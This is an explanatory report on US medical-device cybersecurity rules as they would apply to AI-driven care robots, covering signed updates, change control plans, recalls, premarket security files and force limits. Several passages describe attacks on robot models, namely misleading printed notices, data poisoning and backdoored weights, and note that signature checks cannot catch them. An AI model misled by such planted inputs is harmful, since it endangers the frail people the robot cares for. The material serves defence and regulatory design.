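Testers have to search a learned model for failures as an attacker would. If they find none, a team with other methods or more time still might. Retraining also changes the weights, so a search of the old model is weak evidence about the new one. Limits outside the model offer firmer assurance. If a controller caps the robot's grip force, and engineers have checked that the model can't bypass it, the cap holds in every scene, including those an attacker designed.

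### Delivering the new weights

A digital signature lets a robot check where an update came from and whether anyone has altered it since it was signed, which Contec's monitor did not do. The maker computes a fingerprint of the file and signs it with a secret key, and the robot verifies the signature with the matching public key.

Signing works as well for weights as for code, but it would not reveal tampering during training. In its 2024 guidance, the FDA asks what controls prevent people from maliciously adding or deleting data. Robot makers that train on records from customers' homes, as 1X plans to, need such controls, because anyone who tampered with those robots might also influence the next version of the model. Signing also doesn't help when a supplier changes a language model on a server, because the robot receives no file to check.

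The FDA also wants makers to describe the whole path an update takes, including equipment they do not control. Its example is the path from an update server to the clinic machine that programs heart implants. For a care robot, the path would include the family's Wi-Fi router.

After a bad update, the maker may want to roll the device back to an earlier version. Most of the expected pacemaker malfunctions were rollbacks of this kind, and they left patients no worse off than before. Rolling back a security patch, however, restores the flaw it was meant to fix. The old file still has a valid signature, so an attacker may be able to make a robot reinstall it. A robot should therefore refuse old versions unless the maker specifically authorises one. The maker also has to check that the old weights still work with the current controller, because it may have updated the two separately.

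An update can be dangerous while the robot is in use. A pacemaker has a backup mode that keeps the heart beating, but a care robot has no fallback as simple as that. It can safely stand still beside an empty chair, but not while it is holding someone halfway out of bed. The FDA mentions installing updates automatically while a device is idle as one option, and asks how the maker will check critical safety features such as alarms afterwards. But even when a care robot is idle at three in the morning, someone may wake up needing the toilet and be unable to wait for it to restart.

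The robot may also behave differently after an update. Release notes will not prepare a person with dementia who has learned how quickly it approaches and where it stops. The FDA asks makers whether users can review the new instructions before an update or refuse it. These options would help a carer more than the person being cared for, and refusing the update would leave the robot vulnerable.

Makers can limit the damage from a bad update by installing it on a few robots first. If 100 robots each do 50 jobs a day for a week, they will do 35,000 jobs, and a regression that causes one failure in 1,000 jobs will appear about 35 times. This is much more evidence than most laboratories could produce. But those 35 failures would happen to people who depend on the robots, and everyone else would wait another week for the security fix.

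### Predetermined change control plans

A maker that had to ask the FDA for permission each time it retrained a model would patch very slowly. It can avoid this with a predetermined change control plan, which the FDA approves along with the device. The maker can then make the changes specified in the plan without a new submission. Section 515C of the US law on medical devices, which Congress added in 2022, allows such plans for every type of device. The plans are optional, as FDA staff explained in the FDA webinar *Final Guidance* (2025).

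The current text for AI devices is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), issued in August 2025. It replaced the December 2024 version. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, describe the three parts that a plan must have:

- a description of the specific changes the maker intends to make
- a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing each change, including cybersecurity checks and the conditions for a rollback
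- an assessment of the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together.

The maker has to follow the plan exactly. A change that is missing from the plan, or that cannot meet the plan's test criteria, will usually need a new submission. In Brown and Szewczyk's example, the maker of patient-monitoring software could use a plan to retrain its model to reduce false alarms, but not to add a new kind of prediction.

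The guidance doesn't rule out retraining for security. A plan is for changes that would otherwise need a new submission, and retraining often would because it can alter what the device does to a patient. The FDA accepts retraining on new data from the same group of intended users and the same type and range of input. Pictures of kitchens with printed notices in them would probably qualify if they came from a camera the robot already used.

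The change must also be specific enough to test. In the webinar, FDA staff described a hypothetical imaging system that highlights possible cancers. Its plan allowed the maker to speed up detection as long as accuracy stayed above a set level. After retraining, the system was 20% faster and equally accurate, so the maker did not need to make a submission. A robot maker could write a similar plan for misleading notices. The plan would require the rate of wrong items on a sealed set of test scenes to fall below a stated figure, and success at every other task to stay within a stated margin of the original.

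Such a plan would cover only attacks the maker had foreseen. If the maker had planned for attacks using printed notices and a researcher then misled the robot with sound, the repair would probably need a new submission. The tests could also go out of date, because the plan fixes the pass mark in advance while attackers can change their methods. A maker that found a better way to search for failures could run extra tests, but replacing the approved ones might count as a deviation. The FDA also advises that if a retrained model fails its tests and the maker can't resolve the failure, it should record this and not release the change. This is sensible for ordinary improvements, but in a security case it leaves the known flaw in place.

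A robot maker that buys its model may be unable to write the plan. The FDA wants to know how the maker will gather its training and test data and how that data relates to the data used to develop the original model, but the supplier may not share that information. If the supplier runs the model on its own server and updates it whenever it likes, the maker cannot promise that every change will follow the plan.

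The FDA has not settled how well these plans suit general-purpose models. In *FDA Perspective*, a presentation on mental health devices that use generative AI, Guerrieri (2025) asks how specific a planned change to this technology can be and what limits automatic updates would need. Care robots that accept any spoken request raise the same questions. According to RAPS, a professional body for regulatory specialists, the FDA also lists changes to the update process among those that may require a submission, so even a repair to the update system may need the FDA's permission.

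Brown and Szewczyk describe six example scenarios in the guidance, and none involves retraining a model to resist an attack. A maker that wanted a plan for such retraining would have to work out the details with the FDA. It would also need a remedy for attacks outside the plan. It could temporarily stop its robots from fetching medicine, much as Contec's patch removed the monitor's networking, but a person would have to bring the medicine in the meantime.

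## When does a security flaw lead to a recall?

In the United States, a security flaw in a medical device leads to a recall when its maker corrects or removes the device because the flaw breaks the law or may harm someone. If US law treated a care robot as a medical device, its maker could carry out a recall just by sending a command that stopped the robot from fetching medicine.

### Corrections, removals and classes

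Under FDA's *Recalls, Corrections and Removals (Devices)*, a correction means repairing, relabeling or inspecting a device, or changing its settings, where it is. A removal means taking the device somewhere else for the same kinds of work. A recalled implant can stay in the body. According to FDA's *What is a Medical Device Recall?*, companies often ask doctors to discuss with patients whether taking the implant out is riskier than leaving it in.

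Makers start almost all recalls themselves. A maker that corrects or removes a device to reduce a risk to health must tell the FDA within 10 working days of starting. The FDA then decides how serious the danger is:

- Class I: the product has a reasonable probability of causing serious harm or death.
- Class II: the product may cause temporary or reversible harm, or has a remote chance of causing serious harm.
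- Class III: the product is unlikely to harm anyone. The maker has to keep a record but need not report the recall.

The maker can act before this decision. While the recall is open, it usually reports to the FDA every two to four weeks on how many customers it has reached and how many products it has corrected. It may also have to check that customers followed the recall instructions, and the recall plan sets how many to contact, from all of them to none. The FDA closes a recall when it judges that the maker has made all reasonable efforts, so a recall can end with some devices uncorrected.

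If a maker refuses to act on a dangerous device, the FDA can order it to stop distribution and tell users to stop using the device. The FDA can later extend the order to a recall, but has rarely needed to.

Makers don't have to report routine servicing, such as replacing a worn battery. Identical repairs to many units don't count as routine servicing, so a robot maker could not use this exemption for an update to its whole fleet. Most security patches don't have to be reported either, but for a different reason.

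### Controlled and uncontrolled risk

The FDA's *Postmarket Management of Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2016) asks makers to judge how easily someone could exploit a flaw and how badly that could hurt a patient. The risk is controlled if existing safeguards leave an acceptably low chance of harm, and uncontrolled if they do not. The FDA wants makers to decide which it is, even when the case is unclear. The guidance is not legally binding, although the reporting rule behind it is.

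In two of the FDA's examples, the maker left an unused communication port open. One device's design stops outsiders from installing their own software remotely, so the risk is controlled and closing the port is a routine update that the maker need not report. The other device has no such protection, and an outsider could change how it works. That risk is uncontrolled, and the maker must normally report the correction.

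The FDA does not intend to enforce the reporting rule for an uncontrolled risk if the maker meets four conditions:

- Nobody knows of a death or serious injury linked to the flaw.
- Within 30 days of learning about the flaw, the maker warns its customers, identifies temporary safeguards and plans a repair.
- Within 60 days, the maker tests and distributes a fix that makes the risk acceptable.
- The maker takes an active part in an information sharing and analysis organisation, a group through which companies exchange news of threats, and gives it copies of the customer warnings.

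This gives makers a good reason to act quickly and warn customers. It also lets a maker correct a dangerous flaw without a formal report, so the public may have no recall record to consult.

The conditions would be hard to apply to a learned model. The 60 days begin when the maker learns of the vulnerability, but a maker that needs dozens of attempts to reproduce a failure could argue about when that was. The maker might also retrain the model within 60 days but still lack enough evidence that the risk is now acceptable. The FDA accepts a safeguard outside the device as a long-term solution if it reduces the risk enough, so a robot maker might depend on restrictions, such as telling care homes to keep medicines out of the robot's reach.

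The likelihood of an attack is also hard to estimate. When no data exist, makers may assume that the attack will happen, although the FDA would prefer them to use a scoring system such as CVSS. In a robot that lifts people, that assumption would make almost every model flaw an uncontrolled risk, but CVSS leaves out how often an attack succeeds.

The guidance also defines patient harm as physical injury or damage to health, so a leak of private data does not count. By that standard, Energize Lab could have handled the exposure of its Eiliko robots' conversations with a routine update. Using the same access to frighten a person with dementia might damage their health, which would count as patient harm.

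### Three security recalls

Medtronic, Edan and GE HealthCare all recalled products over security flaws, but only Medtronic asked users to send anything back.

| | Medtronic insulin pump remotes | Edan monitoring equipment | GE Centricity Universal Viewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First notice to customers | August 2018 | October 2025 | January 2026 |
| FDA class | I | II | II |
| Units | 231,732 worldwide | 195 central systems and 3,141 iM8 monitors | 40 of version 5.0 and 1,568 of version 7.0 |
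| What the maker told users | Take precautions; from October 2021, stop using the remote and return it | Check the network settings and change them if necessary | Keep using the viewer with safeguards until GE corrects it |
| Units corrected or returned | Not published | Not published | Not published |

The makers are supposed to report the number of corrected products to the FDA, but the public records of these recalls give only the number of units affected. So outsiders cannot tell how well any of the three recalls worked.

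#### Medtronic

Medtronic (2018) compares its insulin pump remote to a key fob. A person with diabetes can use it to take a dose without reaching for the pump. In May 2018 a researcher reported that someone nearby could imitate the remote's signal and make the pump deliver an unwanted dose.

In its *Urgent Field Safety Notification* (2018), dated 7 August, Medtronic let customers keep the remote but suggested turning off the quick-dose feature when they weren't using it and paying attention to the pump's alerts. It also told them that any safety notice counts as a recall but that this one was "the lowest level". The FDA classified the recall as Class I, the highest level. RegDataLab's *Z-0177-2020 Class I Terminated* (2019), a copy of the FDA's record for one of the two models, has a report date of November 2019, fifteen months after Medtronic's letter.

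Medtronic sent that letter more than two months after the researcher's report, so it would have missed the 30-day step in the FDA's guidance. It also wrote only to users whose pumps were under warranty. In its *Urgent Medical Device Recall* (2021), Medtronic finally wrote to everyone it believed might still have a remote, telling them to stop using it immediately, disconnect it and return it in prepaid packaging.

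Medtronic now thought that the remote's risks outweighed its benefits, although the flaw had not changed. An attack still required the user to have switched on optional features and to ignore the pump's alerts, and Medtronic still had no reports of injuries. The company had no safer remote to offer, but people could still take insulin using the buttons on the pump, with some loss of convenience and privacy.

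RegDataLab's *Z-0178-2020 Class I Terminated* (2019) lists 90,213 remotes of one model and 141,519 of the other, which together make up the worldwide total. Far fewer were probably still in use by 2021. SecurityWeek, citing the FDA, reports that more than 31,000 devices were recalled in the United States, while *Medtronic Insulin Pump Remote Controller Amplify Alert* (2021), from the US health department's HC3, gives the same number as an estimate of units in use. The FDA closed the recall in March 2024, more than five and a half years after it began.

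#### Edan

Edan recalled a central system that collects readings from patient monitors after the FDA wrote to the company about possible security problems in several products (FDA, *Class 2 Device Recall EDAN*, 2026). Edan had printed a public internet address as an example in the user manual and had also used one as a factory setting. Claroty thought Contec had made much the same mistake with its monitors.

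Edan emailed customers on 24 October 2025 and sent detailed instructions on 6 November. The company asked them to check whether their equipment used the address, change it if so, attach a correction to the manual and return a signed form. Anyone who had resold the equipment had to pass on the warning. Customers made the corrections themselves, so Edan would know about a repair only if they reported it. The same recall included the iM8 monitors, according to PlainRecalls (2026).

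#### GE

GE's Centricity Universal Viewer displays medical images such as mammograms. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Centricity Universal Viewer 6.0* (2026) describes a flaw that could expose users' login details on the computer where they view the images. Someone with those details might alter data or make the system unavailable. GE told hospitals to keep using the viewer, secure their workstations and, where possible, have staff log in through the hospital's central account system. It promised to correct every affected product for free.

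A GE spokesperson said that an intruder would need physical access to the workstation and that the company had no reports of unauthorised access to patient data (Iversen, 2026, *FDA classifies GE HealthCare imaging software correction as Class II recall*). Hospitals might reasonably prefer a viewer with this flaw to no viewer, since doctors need the images.

GE had already recalled software from the same family in February 2025 because outsiders could discover its service staff's login details. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall GE Healthcare* (2025) lists only four units, and in May GE sent instructions for changing the passwords. One of the four has the same installation number as a unit in the 2026 recall, so the same hospital system was recalled twice within a year.

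### Recalling a version of a model

The closest precedents for a care robot recall on the FDA's list are probably two recalls of wheelchair equipment, though neither involved a learned model. In September 2025, according to the FDA, the Belgian company mo-Vis issued a correction for electric wheelchair joysticks because of a firmware error. Two months later, Permobil removed every SpeedControl dial used with its SmartDrive wheelchair motors.

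A company can also recall software by version. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Medtronic MiniMed Paradigm Model MMT523 Insulin Pump* (2020) covers pumps with "all software versions 2.4A or lower", and GE's recall lists ranges of versions. A robot maker could recall every robot that runs a particular set of weights.

Identifying those robots would take more than a serial number. A motor from a faulty batch stays in the robot until somebody replaces it, but the robot's model weights may change every month. A robot that returns to the faulty version after a failed update would need the recall again. To tell a care home whether the faulty model was running when a resident fell in March, the maker would need a dated log of the versions on each robot. If the model ran on a server, the maker would need to know which robots had used it and when. The FDA advises makers to keep distribution records for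 longer than a product's expected use, and robot makers could keep version logs for at least as long.

### When every robot has the same flaw

A faulty batch of motors would affect some of a company's robots, and a care home might have others that could take over. But if an AI model is faulty, every robot that runs it could be affected on the same day. Staff in the home, and in neighbouring homes that had bought the same product, would then have to do all the robots' work at once.

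The flaw might also affect other companies' robots. The FDA recommends that a maker who finds a flaw in one device check its other products. When several makers build on one supplier's model, the check has to include the other companies' robots too. The supplier knows which makers have its model, and each maker knows which homes have its robots, so they have to work together to find everyone affected.

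### Switching robots off

A maker could respond by disabling its robots remotely. Under the FDA's definitions this would be a correction, because the robots would stay where they are, but people who relied on them would lose their help, as they would in a removal. If criminals were already controlling a fleet, disabling it might be the only safe choice. A robot that received the command while lifting someone would have to put the person down first. The command would also be a serious security risk, because anyone who gained control of it could stop every robot at once.

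For most flaws, restricting what the robot does would be less harmful than recalling it. If printed notices could make it bring the wrong tablets, the maker could stop it from fetching medicine and let it continue steadying people as they walk. This works when the flaw affects a known task. With a model backdoor, the maker may not know which tasks are safe, and it might have to stop the robot from touching anyone until it found out.

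Under the FDA's guidance, a safeguard should not introduce more risk than the original flaw. Suppose that 10,000 people each use a robot to steady them on five trips to the toilet a day, and that walking without it causes one extra fall in every 10,000 trips. Switching off the robots would cause five extra falls a day, or 300 over the 60 days the guidance allows for a fix. Unless the flaw was likely to cause at least as much harm in that time, switching them off would make people less safe. The fall rate is invented, and a robot maker would need to measure the real one before an emergency.

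The FDA also tells makers to consider the continued availability of essential products when they plan a recall. Makers sometimes withdraw equipment that people depend on, as Baxter did when it permanently removed its Life2000 ventilation system in November 2025. For a care robot, the plan might need to include a temporary carer or a loan machine, which a maker that has gone out of business could not provide.

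### Would remote updates make recalls unnecessary?

Remote updates can reach people whom recall letters miss. SharkNinja fixed its vacuum flaw on its own servers, whereas Medtronic took three years to write to users whose pumps were out of warranty. In January 2023, Medtronic was still repeating its notice about a separate 2019 pump recall to make sure all active users knew, according to its *Urgent* (2023). A company that can repair every robot overnight might reasonably ask why it should also send a letter that could frighten some people into giving up a machine that keeps them safe.

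But a remote repair is still a correction, and it does only part of what a recall does. It doesn't help a family find out whether the flaw caused last month's fall, and it doesn't warn other makers that use the same model. Offline robots won't receive it. The maker may also be wrong about the danger or the repair. Medtronic told users that its recall was at the lowest level, and DJI said it had fixed its vacuums when thousands were still exposed. Without the FDA's records, nobody outside GE and its customers could easily have noticed that GE had recalled one installation twice.

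Public notice has often been slow. The FDA posted its entry for the Edan recall three months after Edan's first email, and its entry for GE's viewer six weeks after GE's letter. The FDA has tried to shorten such delays by publishing early alerts before it finishes assessing a recall. Periop Leader (2025) reports that most alerts in the pilot came 7 to 11 days after the company's letter, while a Philips ventilator recall outside the pilot took three months to become public. Since 29 September 2025, the FDA has issued early alerts for potentially high-risk corrections and removals of all types of device.

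Publishing warnings about every small update would not help, because people would soon stop reading them. The line between controlled and uncontrolled risk is a sensible starting point for deciding what to publish. Even if an uncontrolled risk in a care robot is fixed quickly, a public entry should still give the affected versions, the dates and what the robots might have done. Patients and carers also need a version of the entry that they can act on. Scott Lucas of the patient safety organisation ECRI has argued that alerts about home-use devices must be clear to patients.

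Tracking should be easier for robots than it was for insulin pump remotes. A connected robot can report which software version it is running, so its maker could publish the share of robots that have the fix. That figure is missing from the public records of all three recalls above. The maker could also phone the owners of robots that had not reported.

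## What must be shown before a connected device is sold?

Before a connected medical device goes on sale in the United States, its maker must show the FDA how it will handle security flaws, why the design is reasonably secure and what software the device contains. The maker of a care robot would have more to explain, because the required documents describe code much better than they describe a learned model. Unlike a recall, this review happens while the maker can still change the design.

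### Section 524B

Congress added section 524B to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act in December 2022. It applies to premarket submissions (the files makers give the FDA to get permission to sell a device) for "cyber devices". The U.S. Code's *Ensuring cybersecurity of devices* defines these as devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and have technical features that could be vulnerable to cyber threats.

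The FDA broadly interprets the ability to connect. It counts devices with Bluetooth and devices with a USB port that only technicians use, because somebody may connect them even if the maker didn't intend it. Almost any care robot would be a cyber device if US law treated it as a medical device.

The maker of a cyber device has three duties:

- It must give the FDA a plan for finding and addressing vulnerabilities after sale, including coordinated disclosure.
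- It must have processes that give reasonable assurance that the device and related systems are secure, and it must provide patches. Known unacceptable flaws need patches on a regular, justified cycle. Critical flaws that could cause uncontrolled risks need them as soon as possible.
- It must give the FDA an SBOM that includes commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf components.

The FDA can add requirements by regulation and exempt certain types of device. Federal law prohibits failing to meet the requirements for security processes and patches.

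The FDA counts a maker's update servers among the related systems. This would matter for robots, since the flaws that affected Shark's and DJI's vacuums were on the companies' servers. A robot maker under the same duty would have to secure its cloud service as well as the robot.

According to the FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, the law does not apply to submissions made before 29 March 2023. It covers a device already on sale only when the maker plans a change that needs a new submission. A pump cleared in 2022 could stay in use at a hospital for ten years without its maker ever filing an SBOM.

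The FDA's guidance of February 2026 is much more detailed than the law.

| Subject | Section 524B requires | The FDA recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws found after sale | A plan, including coordinated disclosure | Named staff, regular security tests and a timeline for patches |
| Security of the design | Processes that give reasonable assurance | A threat model, a risk assessment, architecture diagrams, controls and test reports |
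| Software components | An SBOM | A machine-readable SBOM, with the support status, end-of-support date and known flaws of each component |
| Information for users | No specific duty | Secure settings, an SBOM and the date when support ends |

Makers may depart from the FDA's guidance if their approach satisfies the law. In practice, however, FDA reviewers expect them to follow it, according to *Regulatory Approaches to Cybersecurity Risk Management for AI-Enabled Medical Device Software* (Jung and Son, 2026). Jung has prepared submissions in the United States, Korea and the European Union, so this is partly a practitioner's view.

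### What the FDA wants in the file

A threat model is a structured account of who might attack a system, how, and with what effects. The FDA wants it to cover a device's whole life, from suppliers and manufacturing to updates and disposal. It should also state the maker's assumptions. For example, makers should assume that a hospital's network is hostile and that an intruder can alter or block messages on it. For a care robot, the equivalent assumption would be that an outsider can choose some of the words, pictures and sounds in the room.

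Engineers often estimate the risk of a breakdown from past failures. The FDA considers this method unsuitable for attacks because past incidents do not show how likely the next one is. Makers should instead judge how easily someone could exploit each flaw. They can either assume the worst and protect the device accordingly or justify a milder assumption. The FDA also expects attacks to become easier as a device ages, so if a hired tester can break in before sale, criminals will probably find it easier a few years later.

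This approach suits learned models quite well, provided that nobody mistakes an attack's success rate for the chance that an attack will happen. A flaw can be easy to exploit even if each attempt is unlikely to succeed. Suppose a misleading notice works 5% of the times a robot sees it. If the robot passes the notice 20 times a day and each pass is independent, the chance that the notice works at least once that day is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%.

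The FDA also asks for four kinds of diagram with explanations, which it calls architecture views:

- The global system view shows the device and everything it connects to, including the patient's home network.
- The multi-patient harm view explains how the maker would prevent or respond to an attack on many devices at once.
- The updatability and patchability view follows an update from the maker to the device.
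- Security use case views cover the functions through which an attack could affect safety, in each state of the device, such as standby or delivering treatment.

The FDA bases the multi-patient view on connections between devices. A care robot's maker would also need to consider unconnected robots that run the same weights, since the same misleading input could affect all of them.

The recommended security controls fall into eight categories: authentication, authorisation, cryptography, integrity of code and data, confidentiality, logging, recovery, and updates. Several address flaws researchers have found in robots.

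| The FDA's recommendation | Robot flaw it addresses |
|---|---|
| Avoid default or easily guessed passwords | MiR printed default wireless passwords in its user guides |
| Prevent the takeover of one device from revealing other devices' keys | Unitree's 2025 robots shared built-in keys |
| Give each user and function only the access it needs | Shark's certificates could command other vacuums, and the G1's language model could run commands as root |
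| Refuse any connection that the maker has not expressly allowed | The Vision 60 accepted commands without a login |
| Specify how well the device works when it loses communication | An outsider could cut off the Vision 60's operator |

A maker that followed these recommendations would have avoided many of the flaws published so far. The recommendations offer much less protection against a misleading notice posted where a robot's camera can see it. Cryptographic checks can confirm that a camera image reached the computer unaltered, but the FDA notes that such checks "do not verify data validity", so an unaltered image of the notice would pass.

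Makers should also submit evidence that the controls work. Testers should give the device malformed input, scan it for known flaws, look for built-in passwords and try to break in. The FDA wants to know how independent the testers were, how long they spent and what they found. If the maker hired an outside company, it should submit that company's original report and explain any findings it has not acted on. Testing should continue after sale, perhaps once a year.

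The maker should tell users in the labelling how to set up the device securely, how it responds to suspicious activity and when support will end. The maker may leave some security tasks to users, but only if they can carry them out. The FDA suggests including these tasks in usability tests, since the user may be a patient or a relative with little technical knowledge.

The amount of paperwork depends on the risk. A thermometer with no connections needs little, but one in a safety-critical system needs much more. For clinical trials of unapproved devices, the FDA recommends a shorter file and a consent form that mentions cybersecurity risks.

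Poor security alone can keep a device off the market. Most makers use a route called 510(k), in which they show that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The FDA's example is alarm software for a nursing station that lacks the encryption needed against a newly identified threat. If the maker could not supply adequate test data, the FDA would probably find the software not equivalent, because nurses rely on the alarms being accurate.

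### Evidence that the rules made a difference

The clearest change is in how the FDA screens submissions. According to PubKGroup, a news service for government contractors, an earlier review by the US health department's inspector general found that FDA staff often asked makers for missing security documents, but the checklists they used to screen files for completeness didn't cover cybersecurity. The FDA says it now puts a 510(k) submission on hold if its cybersecurity section is inaccurate or lacks the relevant attachments.

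Many makers still do not give the FDA enough evidence. Blue Goat Cyber's *Press kit* (2026) summarises a review of more than 30 letters in which the FDA asked makers for additional information. The FDA pointed out gaps in the SBOM in 90% of these letters. The maker had usually supplied one but left out each component's support status or end-of-support date, or used a format that software could not read. Reviewers also rejected vulnerability scans from makers that had not tried to break into the device's software. In one letter, they complained nine times that the maker had provided only a high-level description.

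Reviewers criticized some makers for still estimating how likely an attack was instead of how easy it would be. Blue Goat Cyber found this criticism in 30% of the letters. Reviewers also challenged makers that cited screws, enclosures or trained staff as protection.

Blue Goat Cyber sells help with these submissions, so it benefits when they look difficult. The letters also went only to makers whose files had raised questions, so they can't show how many submissions had problems. They show FDA reviewers enforcing details that are in the guidance but not in the law.

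Public summaries of authorised devices provide a broader but weaker measure. In *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025) examined all 168 machine-learning devices that the FDA authorised in 2024. The summaries of 91 devices (54.2%) mentioned cybersecurity. The share of full submissions that covered it was probably much higher, because a maker can describe its security to the FDA and leave it out of the summary. Some submissions may also predate the law, since the longest review took 887 days. Without a comparable figure from before 2023, the result cannot show a change.

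It is even harder to tell whether the devices themselves have become safer. *Cybersecurity breaches in medical devices* analyses the FDA's cybersecurity alerts from June 2013 to January 2025, a period that includes March 2023, when section 524B's requirements took effect. But the number of alerts is a poor measure of safety, because it could rise if devices got worse or if more researchers looked for flaws and more makers admitted them.

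The FDA recommends that makers record the percentage of flaws they have patched, how long each patch took and how long it took to reach devices in use, and that they include these figures in their submissions when they have them. If the FDA published separate averages for devices authorised before and after March 2023, outsiders could see whether the later devices received patches sooner.

### The Illumina settlement

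The best-known enforcement case over the security of a medical technology company's products relied on the False Claims Act, which penalises companies that defraud the US government, rather than on section 524B. In July 2025 Illumina, a maker of gene sequencing machines, agreed to pay $9.8 million to settle the case.

The Justice Department's *Illumina Inc. to Pay $9.8M to Resolve False Claims Act Allegations* describes sales to federal agencies between February 2016 and September 2023. The government alleged that Illumina knowingly failed to build security into its software, did not give its product security staff enough support and failed to correct design features that created vulnerabilities. It also alleged that Illumina falsely claimed to follow recognised security standards. The announcement does not mention a break-in or an injured patient.

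Erica Lenore, a former Illumina director, brought the case as a whistleblower and received $1.9 million of the settlement. Illumina denied the allegations and, according to SC Media's *Illumina to pay $9.8M to resolve alleged cyber faults*, settled to avoid further expense and uncertainty. No court decided whether the allegations were true.

The case shows that makers can face financial consequences for what they say about security, even without proof that a flaw caused harm. In *From Vulnerability to Violation* (2025), the law firm Morgan Lewis connects section 524B with this kind of enforcement. A company that promises the FDA regular patches and then sells unpatched devices to a federal hospital could face similar claims.

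The main limitation for care robots is that the False Claims Act protects only government money. It could apply to a robot bought by a veterans' hospital, but a family that spent its own $20,000 on one would need another remedy. Whistleblowers may matter even more for learned models than for ordinary software, because outsiders can rarely tell how a company trained its model or whether it skipped a test.

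### What a care robot's file would add

The FDA has probably not finished its main guidance on AI-enabled devices. It published a draft in January 2025, and Jung and Son still list it as a draft in March 2026. An FDA agenda puts the final version on its B-list, the lower of two priority levels. In October, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported that AI was among the agency's guidance priorities for the 2027 fiscal year.

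The draft covers attacks on models, including data poisoning, in which someone tampers with training data, and model evasion, in which someone designs an input to produce a wrong output. In 2025, Korea published a guideline on submissions for medical devices that use generative AI, while the FDA is still collecting opinions on the subject.

Until the draft becomes final, the cybersecurity guidance is the FDA's main advice on what belongs in the security file. It applies to devices that contain AI, but one of its examples fits learned models badly. The FDA lists a change to an algorithm as unlikely to affect security if the software's architecture, structure and connections stay the same, and the maker can then submit much less documentation.

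Retraining a robot's model often fits that description. The program that runs the model and the robot's network connection stay the same, but the new weights could contain a backdoor or make the robot more likely to follow instructions written on a poster. The FDA can still consider security concerns it knows about, but a care robot's maker should treat new weights as a change that may affect security and submit new test results with them.

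#### Where the weights and data came from

The FDA advises device makers to keep control of their source code throughout a product's life. If a supplier won't share its code, the maker can arrange for an independent party to hold a copy. Makers should also explain how they would replace a component when its supplier stops supporting it.

A copy of a learned model's weights would let a robot maker keep the model running after the supplier closed, but repairing it might require the training data and a record of how the supplier used them. The file should therefore record who collected the data, who could alter them, and each round of training from the original model to the version in the robot. If the supplier refuses to disclose this, the maker should say so and explain what it did instead, such as extra testing.

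A record of how a model was trained is hard to check. A maker could repeat the training, but this is expensive for a large model and rarely produces identical weights. Digital signatures can show who vouched for each dataset and when, but not whether the data were harmless.

#### A model inventory beside the SBOM

An SBOM lists software, and model weights are not software in the usual sense. A robot's SBOM might therefore show which program runs the model but nothing about the model itself. The table shows what an inventory could add for a hypothetical robot that uses a bought vision-language-action model and a language model on a server.

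| Part of the robot | What an SBOM would probably show | What a model inventory would add |
|---|---|---|
| Vision-language-action model | The software that runs it | The supplier, version and digital fingerprint of the weights, and any further training by the robot maker |
| Language model on a server | The software that connects to it | The provider, the version and how much warning the provider gives before changing it |
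| The developer's standing instructions | Nothing | The current version and who may edit it |
| Recordings from customers' homes | Nothing | When the maker collected them, which model used them and how it checked for tampering |

If researchers found a flaw in one supplier's model, regulators could use such inventories to find every robot that ran it. Each maker could also list the other versions it had trained from the same original model.

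Formats for these lists already exist. *A Survey on Mapping Digital Systems with Bill of Materials* (2026) cites version 1.5, published in 2023, of CycloneDX, an open format that can record a machine learning model as a component alongside ordinary software. Making sure that the entries are complete and true is harder.

Ordinary SBOMs already have this problem. *Software Dark Matter* (2026) examines files that SBOM tools miss. Nobody has established how accurate an SBOM should be, so a company can blame a missing component on its tool, and regulators will struggle to enforce the requirement. An inventory of models would be weaker still, because tools can often recognise known software inside a product, but no tool can list a model's training data from its weights.

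An inventory would still be useful if regulators asked for facts they can check. They can compare the fingerprint in the inventory with that of the file on a robot, and ask the supplier whether it released that file. Regulators would still have to trust the maker's account of the training data, but the maker would face consequences if that account were false.

#### Tests against misleading inputs

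The FDA already recommends fuzz testing, in which testers give a device malformed or unexpected data to see whether it crashes or misbehaves. This is useful for testing the code that reads camera images, but a misleading notice on a fridge produces a normal image. So the robot's maker would also need to test valid inputs chosen to mislead the robot.

For each kind of input, the file should give the number of attempts, the number of failures and the conditions. It should cover how the model responds to misleading text, speech and sensor readings, and include a search for backdoors. At least some testers should be independent and free to choose their own methods. They should also try kinds of interference that the maker did not use in training, which Lu and colleagues did not do.

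Every such result should appear beside the robot's ordinary performance, because otherwise a maker could pass by making the robot ignore information it needs, as Watanabe and colleagues' models ignored colour. The file should also include tests on the physical robot, since simulator results can mislead.

The file should state what the tests did not cover. For example, if the testers tried only English notices, the FDA and the buyer should know. A predetermined change control plan could specify which of these tests the maker will repeat after each retraining.

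### Limits that hold whatever the model outputs

A maker can use a conventional controller, like AIREC's, to keep some dangerous movements out of the model's control. A care robot's file could state the maximum speed and force its controller allows and include measurements to prove that these limits hold.

A simple calculation shows how a speed limit controls the force of a collision. Suppose a robot's arm, with effective mass *m*, moves at speed *v* into a person's chest, which has effective mass *M* and behaves like a spring of stiffness *k*. The energy available to compress the chest is ½*μv*², where *μ* = *mM* ÷ (*m* + *M*). At the moment of greatest compression, the spring stores all of that energy, which equals *F*² ÷ 2*k*. Setting the two equal gives the peak force:

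*F* = *v*√(*μk*)

For example, if a 5 kg arm strikes a chest with an effective mass of 40 kg and a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre, the peak force is about 333 newtons at 1 metre per second and 83 newtons at 0.25 metres per second. The controller would have to limit the arm to 0.3 metres per second to keep the peak force from exceeding 100 newtons.

If the arm is also carrying 2.5 kg, the same speed produces about 119 newtons, so the speed limit has to fall to 0.25. The controller could measure the load and adjust the limit, but a wrong measurement would then weaken it. It is safer to assume the heaviest load the arm can carry.

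ISO/TS 15066, an international specification for industrial robots that work beside people, uses a similar model and gives limits for different parts of the body. Those limits are meant for workers, and a care robot needs lower ones because many of the people it touches have fragile bones or skin.

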